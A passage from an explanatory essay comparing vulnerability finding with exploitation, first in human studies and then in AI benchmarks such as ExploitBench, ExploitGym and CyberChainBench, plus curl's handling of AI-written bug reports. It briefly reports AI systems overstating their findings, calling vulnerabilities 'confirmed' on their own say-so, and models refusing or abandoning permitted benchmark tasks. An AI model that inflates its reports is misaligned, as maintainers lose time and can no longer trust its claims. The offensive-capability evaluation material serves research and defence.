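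Several features of the study could have favoured the attack course. The defence course ran first, and its students lost time to computer crashes and full disks. This shortened some of their exercises, and the instructors sometimes skipped discussing the solutions. By the attack course a week later, the instructors had learned to prevent the worst delays and lectured with more confidence. They also knew which result the study was meant to support.

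Overlap between the two courses could also have hidden a real benefit of attacking experience. Mink found it hard to separate attack from defence because administrators use many of the same tools as intruders. The firewall and web application exercises ended up identical in both courses, and the other topics shared some exercises. Everyone did some attacking, so the study compared more practice with less and provides little evidence about people who have had none.

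Mink ran the courses again in 2008 with a clearer separation, but he had not finished analysing the results when he wrote his dissertation, so he left them for a separate publication. *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education* (Mink and Greifeneder, 2010) describes "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach". Security Journey's *Why an offensive approach to security training is effective* overstates the Mannheim research, presenting it as showing that developers learn more from the offensive side because students with offensive training discovered more vulnerabilities. In the 2007 data, those students did find more on average, but the difference was well within chance.

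Attack training may change attitudes more than skill. After the Aachen courses, 36% of the attack students thought their own computers were insecure, against 14% of the defence students, a difference of about five people. Dalgaard, Janssen and colleagues (2023) tested a programme that teaches the methods attackers use to break into systems and, in a study with 34 participants, reported promising results in motivating people to follow security policies. However, someone can follow every policy without being able to recognize an intrusion.

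### Students who attacked each other's programs

Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos (2015), in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?*, directly measured the attacking skill of 75 students in an introductory security course at New York University. In the first week, each student wrote a program that controls access to files. For instance, if a user had permission to add to a file but not to overwrite it, the program had to enforce that limit. In the second week, the students received everyone's programs and wrote attacks to get around as many of them as possible.

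After discarding faulty work, the researchers had 61 defences and 325 attack files from 68 students. They ran every attack file against every defence, which made 19,825 trials. A student's attack score was the share of defences that at least one of the student's files broke or bypassed, which ranged from 23% to 92%. A defence's score was the share of the 68 attackers who failed against it.

The most productive attacks exploited an assumption that many students had made without noticing. Some defences kept one record of permissions for all files instead of one for each. These defences worked as long as only one file was open, so an attack that opened several could defeat many of them. Students who had avoided this mistake in their own defences had also avoided the simple mistakes.

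Students who wrote good defences also wrote good attacks, but many good attackers wrote poor defences. Hooshangi and colleagues concluded that teaching might benefit from more emphasis on defence, but said that their data don't prove causation.

The lopsided pattern may mean only that defending was harder. If 30 of 60 students attacked well, and the only good defenders were 10 of those 30, then every good defender would be a good attacker, but only a third of the good attackers would be good defenders. This would happen if both skills came from general programming ability and defending took more of it. Defending probably did take more, since an attacker could use one idea against dozens of programs, while a defender had to avoid every mistake that any of 68 classmates might exploit.

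They also found that students who could break their own defences had usually written very poor ones. This is almost inevitable, because nobody can break a defence that has no flaws.

The experiment also cannot show whether practice in attacking improves defence, because everyone wrote the defence first. If anything, it is better evidence that practice in defending improves attacking, since a student who has just worked out how to keep permissions separate for each file knows what to look for in classmates' programs. This fits Ford and Allen's view that good defenders already have most of what it takes to attack.

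The assignment also didn't measure recognition by itself. To score as an attacker, a student had to notice a flaw in someone's program and write code that exploited it. A student who noticed the flaw but wrote a faulty attack scored the same as one who noticed nothing. The experiment shows that the ability to attack programs doesn't guarantee the ability to write secure ones, but it can't show whether people who can't attack could still find the flaws.

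### Hackers, testers and code reviewers

Professionals who look for software flaws provide better evidence on whether attacking experience helps people judge code. In 2018 Daniel Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 software testers and white-hat hackers (people who look for vulnerabilities legally, often for a reward). They found that the two groups work in much the same way but get different results, largely because their experience has given them different knowledge of security.

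All three answers are consistent with this. Ledin could say that the hackers learned what to look for by attacking. Ford and Allen could say that the knowledge is what matters, and that a tester might also get it from reading or a good course. Interviews can show how people think they learned something, but not whether they would have learned it some other way, and the researchers did not give the two groups the same test.

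In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review the code of the same small web application, which had known vulnerabilities. None of the reviewers found all of them, and those with more experience were not reliably more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill was probably just a greater willingness to report flaws. NIST described the same trade-off between recall and precision in intrusion detectors.

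The reviewers' experience was mostly in software development and general security work, so the result doesn't show that attacking experience is useless. It does suggest that years of work are a poor substitute for measuring skill. But with only 30 reviewers, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of experience.

### What attacking experience may stand in for

Of these researchers, only Mink assigned people at random to practice attacking, and they practiced for three days. In the other studies, people had chosen their careers or brought existing abilities to the task, so the attackers could have been better at detection even if attacking had taught them nothing.

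Suppose Planner's owners ask 100 programmers to review the deletion function. Twenty are very good, and 80 are ordinary. The very good ones notice the missing ownership check 80% of the time and the ordinary ones 30% of the time, whether or not they have attacked anything. But the very good ones are more likely to enjoy hacking, so 10 of the 20 have taken it up, compared with 10 of the 80 ordinary ones.

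| | Very good programmers | Ordinary programmers | Expected to notice the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have attacking experience | 10 | 10 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Have none | 10 | 70 | 29 of 80 (36%) |

By construction, a hacking course would achieve nothing, but the hackers look so much better that a company that saw these figures might send all its reviewers on one.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar general ability, but they have to measure that ability well. Titles and self-descriptions are a rough measure. Saeed cites a survey of 268 computer users by Cain and others, in which people who called themselves experts knew less about security than those who didn't. *You're better at spotting malware than you think*, from the University of Waterloo, describes an experiment in which 36 people received requests from fake colleagues to download software, some of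 it malicious. The researchers recruited novice, intermediate and expert users. This grouping is sensible for studying office workers, but it can't isolate the effect of attacking experience, because an expert user may never have written an exploit.

Self-selection can also make attacking experience look less useful than it is in a comparison of defenders with professional attackers. Some people become defenders because they have little interest in breaking things and are methodical and patient, qualities that probably help with reading logs.

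Random assignment prevents self-selection from biasing the comparison, but the result still depends on which skills the test covers. Mink's final test included weak passwords, which the attack students had spent extra time learning to crack. It also included warnings in a database that records changes to system files, which only the defence students had practised checking. More password problems would probably have made the attack course look better, and more database problems would have done the same for the defence course.

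Mink saw this and wanted future tests to use problems that students could solve with either attack or defence training. His example was a log file that any user can change. An attack student has learned that intruders delete their traces from logs, and a defence student has learned that logs contain important information about the system. Both should conclude that ordinary users must not be able to edit the file.

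The scoring can also favour one group even when the problems are fair. If researchers gave the Detect task in *BountyBench* to human reviewers, people with attacking experience would almost certainly do better, because the task gives credit only for a working exploit. Comparisons between language models have the same problem.

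## Whether models that find vulnerabilities can also exploit them

Researchers can compare language models more cleanly than people, because they can test the same model separately on finding flaws and on exploiting them. Such tests can show whether a model finds flaws that it can't exploit, which would mean that it can find flaws without being able to exploit them. They can also show whether the models that are best at finding flaws tend to be the best at exploiting them. Both could be true, since a weak model might find flaws it can't exploit while stronger models do better at both.

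### Flaws in Firefox

In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox browser. Anthropic then gave the model these flaws and asked it to write exploits for them. An exploit counted only if it read and wrote a file on the target machine. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's usual protections, including the sandbox, which limits the damage an attacker can do from a web page.

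Opus 4.6 had therefore recognized dozens of flaws but could exploit almost none of them. Anthropic has an interest in telling customers that its models help defenders more than attackers, but that interest is unlikely to explain so large a difference. At least for this model, recognizing a flaw didn't require the ability to exploit it.

Anthropic correctly predicted that the gap would probably not last long (InfoQ, 2026). A month later, it repeated the test with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model offered only to selected partners. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in 250 trials. In 29 more, it gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores of data that help determine what the processor does next. Nearly all the successful runs used the same two flaws.

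Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did better when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test. Judging by the transcripts, Sonnet picked out the same two flaws as the most promising but couldn't turn them into exploits, and it explored more widely once they were gone. If that reading is right, Sonnet could tell which flaws were the most dangerous without being able to exploit them.

Models also improved at finding vulnerabilities, but by less. Mozilla said that Mythos Preview found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, compared with 22 that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 148. This was a twelvefold increase, while the success rate for exploits rose from about 1% or less to 72%. The comparison is rough, because the versions of Firefox differed and Anthropic may have spent more effort on the second search. But recognition came first and exploitation followed as models became more capable,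 as the view that understanding is enough predicts.

### From a crash to control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured how far models get toward a full exploit. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and divided exploitation into 16 capabilities on five levels. An agent first has to make V8 run the faulty code, then trigger the flaw so that the faulty version behaves differently from the repaired one. Next it has to gain some control over memory inside V8's own sandbox, then get past the sandbox, and finally take over the program. A grading program checks each capability. Each model had three tries at each flaw, with up to 300 steps per try.

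The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage:

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the flaw | Gained control inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
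| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) give a higher figure for Mythos Preview in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, counting 21 flaws on which it ran its own code. Their figure is higher because it includes a second round, in which the test software prompted models to keep going or to finish up. GPT-5.5 also reached the top level on one flaw when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's agent software.

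The first column has almost nothing to do with finding vulnerabilities, because Lee and Brumley gave every agent the patch, which shows exactly where the faulty code is. They themselves treat reaching that code as an exercise in reading the patch. Even the second column may overstate the models' ability, since many patches come with a test that triggers the flaw. The table does show how far a proof of concept can be from a usable exploit. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of these flaws but never got past the sandbox.

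The weaker models stopped with widely varying numbers of steps left, so the 300-step limit alone doesn't explain their weaker results. Mythos Preview had the same limit and usually finished its successful exploits between steps 110 and 200. When the weaker models were urged to keep going, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini's count fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended many of its runs early.

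In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more varied set of 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that already triggered it, so it did not have to find the flaw itself. It had two hours to obtain a secret that it could read only by running unauthorised code. The researchers switched off standard defences for the main test, then switched them on and retested each agent on the tasks it had solved.

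| Model | Exploited the given flaw | Share of 898 | Still succeeded with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 1.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 1.3% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0 |

The percentages may understate what the models can do, because some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. Not every flaw has a known exploit, and all the agents' runs together, including some longer ones, solved 239. The comparison between models also isn't perfectly even. Academic researchers designed the benchmark, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had co-authors on it, and Anthropic ran its own models in some of the tests. Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues say that every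 model had identical prompts. Extra instructions are unlikely to explain the tenfold difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

The strongest agents often found flaws that nobody had asked them to find. Mythos Preview got the secret 226 times, and 69 of those times it used a different flaw from the one it had been given. GPT-5.5 did this in 90 of its 210 successes. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the first. Sometimes it decided that the first was hopeless and looked for another. Some of these may have been old flaws that the model remembered, but the pattern gives Ledin's side some support. An agent that tries to exploit one flaw has a reason to examine the code around it closely, so it can find a second flaw that a reviewer who stopped after reporting the first would have missed.

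### When finding is the harder part

The agents in *BountyBench* were better at exploiting flaws described to them than at finding flaws themselves. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues gave eight agents up to three attempts at each task. The Detect and Exploit tasks both required a working exploit, but only the Exploit tasks included a report describing the flaw. With the report, the agents exploited between 32.5% and 67.5% of the flaws. Without it, the best agent succeeded on 12.5% and the others on 5% or less.

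They also tested two intermediate levels of information. In one, the agent was told the general category of the flaw, which in the Lunary case was "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". In the other, it also saw the report's title. Agents performed better with more information. With none, the eight agents together found flaws for which companies had paid $9,700, and with only the category, the total was $18,705. There are fewer than 1,000 such categories, so an agent with a large enough budget could try them one at a time.

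These agents could exploit many flaws that they couldn't find, the reverse of what happened with Firefox. This is probably because the flaws differ. Many of those in *BountyBench*, like Planner's missing ownership check, are hard to notice but easy to exploit, while a memory error in a browser may cause an obvious crash but take great skill to exploit. So neither finding nor exploiting is harder in general, and a developer can't judge how dangerous a model is from the gap between the two skills on one kind of flaw.

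The software around a model also affects its scores. With Codex, o3-high was much better at repairing flaws than at exploiting them, but in a simpler agent that Zhang and colleagues built, it repaired 35% of the flaws and exploited 37.5%. They suggest that Codex's file-editing tools help with repairs but not necessarily with exploits.

Smart contracts are programs stored on a blockchain that hold and move money, and attackers can often steal that money as soon as they understand a flaw. In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released *EVMbench*, a benchmark of 120 flaws from audits of 40 code repositories, with separate tasks for detecting, repairing and exploiting them. In the detection task, the agent writes a report, and another model checks which of the known flaws appear in it. Unlike the detection task in *BountyBench*, this doesn't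 require an exploit. The highest scores were 45.6% for detecting the flaws and 72.2% for exploiting a smaller selection of them. One agent's exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% when it received hints from people, and *EVMbench* concludes that agents were limited mainly by their ability to find the flaws.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, disagreed. They suspected that the models had seen many of the flaws in training, because most of the audits were old. So they collected 22 real thefts that happened after all the tested models were released. In a detection test, Opus 4.6 identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 thefts they could grade. But when five agents had up to six hours to exploit each contract, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

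This is strong evidence that a model can describe a flaw it can't exploit. Peng and colleagues say that it directly contradicts the claim about discovery, but it doesn't quite, because the agents in the exploit test received no hints. They had to find the flaw again before they could use it, and some may have failed at that stage. Repeating the test with the correct description would have settled the matter. Zhou works for BlockSec, which audits smart contracts and has an interest in showing that agents can't replace auditors, just as OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are useful.

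Some models have succeeded at exploiting recently attacked contracts. Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited after January 1, 2026, with eight tries each and no description of the flaw. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, for a simulated profit of $35 million, and the next-best model made about $20 million. Eight tries make for a much easier test than one, and the 12 contracts may have been easier than Peng and colleagues' 22. Even so, the March result of zero out of 110 offers little lasting reassurance.

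### Whether the best finders are the best exploiters

This evidence doesn't show whether models that are better at finding vulnerabilities are also better at exploiting them. Testing that requires scoring the same models separately on each skill, with a score for finding that doesn't depend on a working exploit. *BountyBench*'s Detect score does depend on one. The Detect scores are also too low to rank the agents, which solved between zero and five of the 40 tasks.

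*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) meets both conditions. It collects 541 real attacks on smart contracts and tests ten models. For detection, the agent had to name the faulty function and choose one of five types of flaw. For exploitation, tested on 200 cases, the agent was given the function and the type of flaw and had to write an attack that worked on a copy of the blockchain from just before the real attack. The exploitation score is the share of the real attacker's profit that the agent captured, averaged over the cases.

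| Model | Detection score | Rank | Exploitation score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5% | 1 | 43.7% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2% | 2 | 20.2% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8% | 3 | 42.3% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.5% | 4 | 43.3% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.9% | 5 | 37.4% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6% | 6 | 36.6% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.7% | 7 | 17.5% | 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.8% | 8 | 24.9% | 6 |
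| Kimi K2.6 | 6.5% | 9 | 3.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 4.6% | 10 | 12.0% | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/990, or about 0.77. If the skills were unrelated, a correlation this strong would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, though that calculation assumes the models are independent, and several come from the same company. Gemini accounts for 25 of the 38. The correlation among the other nine models is 0.95.

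Peng and colleagues' results look very different. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings on EVMbench's detection and exploitation tasks, and the correlation between the two rankings is about −0.2. Many of these combinations are the same model with a different amount of reasoning, and averaging the results for each model leaves eight models and a correlation of practically zero. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 combinations in detection but tied for fourth of 15 in exploitation. Sonnet 4.6 was the best at exploitation, although it detected far fewer flaws than Opus 4.6.

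Peng and colleagues' data are too noisy to establish their conclusion that a model's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on the other. The exploit test has only 16 tasks, and most combinations ran once. A model that would solve 40% of such tasks in the long run could easily score 28% or 52% on 16 of them. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% with the least reasoning, 16.7% with a medium amount and 29.2% with the most, which looks more like luck than a real effect of reasoning. Noise this large pushes any measured correlation toward zero.

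Their models were also more alike. All but one, which took only the detection test, were recent products of leading companies, while Huang and colleagues included models that scored close to zero. A mixture of strong and weak models will produce a high correlation between almost any two difficult skills, just as height predicts basketball ability well among people in general but poorly among professionals, who are all tall.

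This suggests that general ability, which helps with both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, explains much of the 0.77 correlation. If general ability had a correlation of 0.88 with each skill and the skills had nothing else in common, their correlation would be 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, without either skill contributing to the other. The data can't show that this is what happened, but the correlation can be explained without any further connection between the skills.

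Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best evidence that a highly capable model can be relatively better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Huang and colleagues ranked it second in detection and seventh in exploitation, and Peng and colleagues ranked it fourth out of 26 in detection and tenth out of 15 in exploitation. The pattern is more credible because the two groups tested different contracts. Wang and colleagues noticed that Gemini often gave up after deciding that a flaw couldn't be exploited, which would lower its exploit scores whatever its ability. But giving up early can't be the whole explanation, since its exploit tasks in *CyberChainBench* cost $14.92 on average, more than any other model's.

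A developer could test the connection between finding and exploiting flaws more directly by changing one skill and measuring the other. Anthropic came close when it tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of Opus 4.7 during training. In *ExploitGym*, Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws, and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15. But in *CyberChainBench*, Opus 4.7 was slightly better than Opus 4.6 at both finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's training may have affected exploits of memory errors more than attacks on smart contracts, or it may have made the model less persistent. Opus 4.7 worked for an average of 14 minutes on each *ExploitGym* task, and Opus 4.6 for 67. Outsiders would need a version of Opus 4.7 without this training to determine what the training changed.

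A refusal can look like inability in the same way. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the *ExploitGym* tasks on safety grounds, even though the researchers had special access with the usual filters off. With OpenAI's filters on, GPT-5.5 never got as far as building an exploit. OpenAI's agents in *BountyBench* also refused more than 10% of the time. These refusals lower scores for exploiting more than for finding, which makes models look more like pure defenders than they are.

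### What the detection tests leave out

The detection scores in the two smart-contract benchmarks come from code known to contain a flaw. In *CyberChainBench*, the agent knows that the contract is flawed and has to find the flaw. *EVMbench*'s Detect task counts the known flaws that appear in the report and doesn't penalize false ones, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent can raise its score by reporting everything that looks slightly odd. Neither test includes the repaired version of the same code, so a model that reported the same flaw before and after the repair would get full marks, although its judgement would be worthless to a defender. *BountyBench* does check whether a model can tell the two versions apart, but it requires an exploit to do so. False alarms matter as much here as in intrusion detection, because sound functions far outnumber faulty ones in most programs.

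Choosing which code to show the model also removes much of the work. Schneier cites Aisle's success with older models, but how impressive that is depends on whether the models had to search the whole program or started from the function that contained the flaw. Aisle sells security tools, so it has an interest in the result. Asking whether Planner's deletion function checks ownership nearly gives away the answer. It is harder to notice, among thousands of functions, that this one needs such a check, and the agents in *BountyBench* mostly failed at this kind of search in 2025.

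Models may also seem to recognize some attacks because they remember reading about them. Huang and colleagues compared cases from before 2025 with later ones, which they say happened after every model's training data ended. That seems doubtful for models released in 2026, but the newer attacks have surely been written about less. Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on the older cases to 20.9% on the newer ones, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. The researchers think having read about an attack helps a model more in naming the flaw than in writing a new program to exploit it. The study's design adds to this effect because the exploit task already gives the model the type of flaw and the faulty function, which are what it would be most likely to remember from an article.

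In this test, recognition seemed to depend more than exploitation did on having read about similar attacks. A developer who removes descriptions of attacks from a model's training data might therefore weaken recognition more than exploitation. However, the newer cases may have been harder to identify, and the exploit score also fell.

These benchmarks all test how well models judge code. None tests whether a model can detect a break-in from a day of Planner's logs or recognize a malicious email attachment. Taking over V8 requires detailed knowledge of how programs use memory, but that knowledge doesn't include the local facts that intrusion detection largely depends on, so the code results can't simply be extended to it.

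## Whether a finding must be proved by an exploit

The best practical argument that defenders need practice at attacking comes from false alarms. Claiming that some code is vulnerable takes almost no effort, and the claim is often false, but the people who maintain the software have to read each report and work out whether it is true. A successful attack on a test copy leaves much less room for dispute.

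### How the check works

Suppose a report claims that Planner's customers can delete each other's projects. A tester sets up two copies of Planner that differ only in the proposed repair, and opens accounts at two made-up firms on each. From the first firm's account, she then tries two deletions on each copy:

| | Her own firm's project | The other firm's project |
|---|---|---|
| Current copy | Deleted | Deleted |
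| Repaired copy | Deleted | Refused |

The right-hand column shows that Planner breaks its rule and that the missing check is the cause. The middle column is needed because a copy that didn't work at all would also fail to delete the other firm's project.

Testers need a different sign of failure for memory errors, since a program can overwrite memory it shouldn't touch and keep running. They therefore build the program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it with an error report as soon as certain operations go wrong. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used sanitizers to score AI agents on 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The agent receives the faulty code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers a sanitizer in the faulty version but not in the repaired one. It can submit an input, read the program's output and try again.

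Checks like this suit automated training very well because nobody has to judge the result, a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward, and a developer can run thousands of attempts at once. Zhuo and colleagues relied on the same property when they proposed training agents to attack.

Intrusion detection has no test that easy to run. To find out whether Tuesday's strange login was an attack, an analyst has to call the user or trace what the account did next. She can't rerun the day without the intruder and compare the results. Replaying Ben's deletion would only produce another ordinary log entry. A developer could stage attacks in a replica of a company's network and so know which log entries were malicious, but the model would practise only on attacks somebody had thought to stage. So models may improve faster at exploiting code than at reading logs simply because practice at exploiting is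 much easier to grade.

### What happened at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data, and a great deal of other software relies on it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has kept an unusually open record of the security reports he receives. During 2025 the project, which paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, received more and more machine-written reports of worthless ones. In January 2026, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026), seven submissions arrived within sixteen hours and none described a real vulnerability. Stenberg had already tried cheaper filters. LWN reports that he made people declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it, and that he banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. The project then stopped paying rewards.

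Within weeks the reports improved. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the flood, according to Stenberg (2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). He thought almost all the reports still used AI. The false-report rate of 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current models, but about five in six reports still didn't describe real vulnerabilities, and there were many more of them to read.

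A model's own assurance that a vulnerability is real adds little. In May, a report by Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Tsai (2026), in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes Stenberg, who was amused by the word because the AI itself had done the confirming. After the curl team reviewed the five, one low-impact issue remained, according to Anderegg (2026), in *On curl and Mythos*.

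In November Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, this time each with a reproducer, a script or program that makes the problem happen. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes how the maintainers classified them. The table compares them with the project's ordinary reports. The figures for ordinary reports are approximate because they combine the April rate with a later average for ordinary bugs.

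| Verdict | Ordinary reports in 2026 | Scanner's reports, all with reproducers |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | About 15% | 11% (5) |
| Ordinary bug | About 43% | 80% (36) |
| Neither | About 42% | 9% (4) |

Far fewer of the scanner's reports were worthless, probably in part because they came with reproducers, though many ordinary reports surely had those too. But the share of real vulnerabilities was no higher, partly because the project had become stricter about what it counts as one. Stenberg also thought the reports were "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

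A reproducer shows what a program does, but whether that behaviour is a vulnerability depends on what the program should do. Stenberg, in *Category Archives*, a collection of his posts on security, complains that AI models find combinations of options that misbehave but that no real application would use. Other reporters demonstrate behaviour that the documentation already warns about. One of the scanner's 45 reports described the issue backwards, and its suggested repair would have introduced the flaw. The maintainers needed to know curl to notice this, and the reproducer didn't help.

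Anthropic's wider programme shows a similar gap. By November 2 its models had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, reproducing each issue, and judged 94.2% valid, according to Anthropic. That figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the faulty code isn't normally reachable. By the same loose standard, 41 of the scanner's 45 curl reports (91%) were valid, compared with 5 by the maintainers' standard.

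In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it suspicious in June that maintainers had repaired almost none of the reported flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. By November maintainers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, about 12%. Slow repairs don't show that the findings were false, because a volunteer project that receives dozens of reports at once will be slow to repair even real flaws. But Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 without the outside check, so the 94.2% doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received.

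### The AI Cyber Challenge

In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that worked without human help for about 143 hours. The systems searched real open-source programs written in C and Java, in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise run abnormally. Repairing a flaw earned more points than proving it this way, and a high share of wrong submissions lowered the score.

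Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the competition, counted 25. The finalists then ran their systems on other important software and had found 83 vulnerabilities there by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

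Requiring an input that triggers the flaw excludes imaginary flaws almost by definition, since anyone can rerun the input, but it also excludes some real ones. No system triggered either of two flaws in curl, because the inputs had to pass through calculations, such as encryption, that the language models kept getting wrong. Three teams therefore let their systems repair flaws they couldn't trigger, though only in small numbers and under strict conditions. One program contained the same memory error in five places within a long function, and three systems repaired instances for which they had no proof. Some had recognized the repeated pattern and fixed all the instances together. A maintainer who required a crashing input for each repair would have left the unproven instances unfixed.

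### What a crash proves

The attacking skill needed to prove a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. An input that crashes a program proves a memory error without being a usable attack, as the *ExploitBench* results showed. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes a minimal trigger from an exploit that demonstrates a complete attack.

Access-control flaws usually involve no crash. Anthropic's published list includes one in Temporal, a system for running automated business processes, that let someone in one namespace (a walled-off area for one group of users) delete work in another. A flaw in the chat program Rocket.Chat let people delete files without logging in. The direct way to prove such a flaw is to make a deletion that should be blocked, which is itself an exploit. That exploit is often simple, and it is harmless if the tester owns both accounts.

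So even if every report must include a proof, reporters rarely need the scarce skill of turning a crash into control of a machine. But some faults are hard even to trigger, including the timing errors that Näf and Basin thought were easier to spot by reading the code.

Skill at attacking matters more when someone has to decide how serious a proven flaw is. According to Anthropic, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity by May 2026. They judged 90.6% of the findings valid, but only 62.4% high or critical. By the reviewers' judgement, the model was better at finding real flaws than at rating their severity.

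One curl flaw shows why this is difficult. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a memory error in how curl handles certain uploads, along with a setup for reproducing it. Stenberg explains that a malicious server could in principle use the error to run its own code on the user's machine, but so many conditions have to hold at once that an attempt would most likely just crash curl. The project rated the flaw high but not critical, and released the fix two weeks early. If the maintainers had seen only a crash, they might well have rated it lower. But they decided against "critical" by reasoning about the conditions, without having to attack every kind of system that runs curl.

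### Other ways to check a report

Sanitizers make it possible to prove a memory error without building an attack, but each kind detects only certain mistakes. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the most commonly used sanitizer couldn't detect one planted arithmetic error, and only one team's system chose the right sanitizer. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tried an input only once discarded valid proofs. No sanitizer would detect Planner's missing ownership check, because Ben deleting Ana's project causes no memory error. Wang, Shi and colleagues limited *CyberGym* to memory errors partly because sanitizers detect them reliably.

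Comparing the program before and after a repair shows which flaw an input triggers, but it assumes that a correct repair exists, and a newly discovered flaw has none until someone writes it. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave two AI agents the planted flaws with working proofs and had them write repairs. Of the repairs that passed every automatic check, including a test on the original crashing input, human reviewers rejected 38% from one agent and 46% from the other. Some rejected repairs limited how many times a loop could run instead of correcting the fault that made it endless. With such a repair, the program no longer hangs on the test input, so the comparison appears to succeed although the flaw remains.

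A stricter test requires a full exploit to fail against the repair. Under that test, the best of twelve models that Wang, Zhang and colleagues evaluated in 2025 repaired 5 of 23 flaws. Passing shows only that one exploit has stopped working, and a slightly different one might still succeed. Comparing the flawed and repaired versions can also reject a valuable finding. In *CyberGym*, an input that still crashes the repaired version scores nothing, yet such inputs led the researchers to 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws.

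A formal proof, like the argument about Planner's storage limit, covers every input, but it applies only to the rule that someone wrote down. A correct proof that the deletion function deletes exactly the project it receives would not show whose project it is.

Another option is to have a second model review the report. The AI Cyber Challenge included a test of this. The organizers sent the systems 13 alerts like those that automatic code-checking tools produce, 8 of them valid and 5 not. Two teams relied mainly on a language model's judgement and got 10 and 9 right. Approving everything would have got 8 right, so these scores aren't impressive, though the models date from 2025 and 13 alerts are very few.

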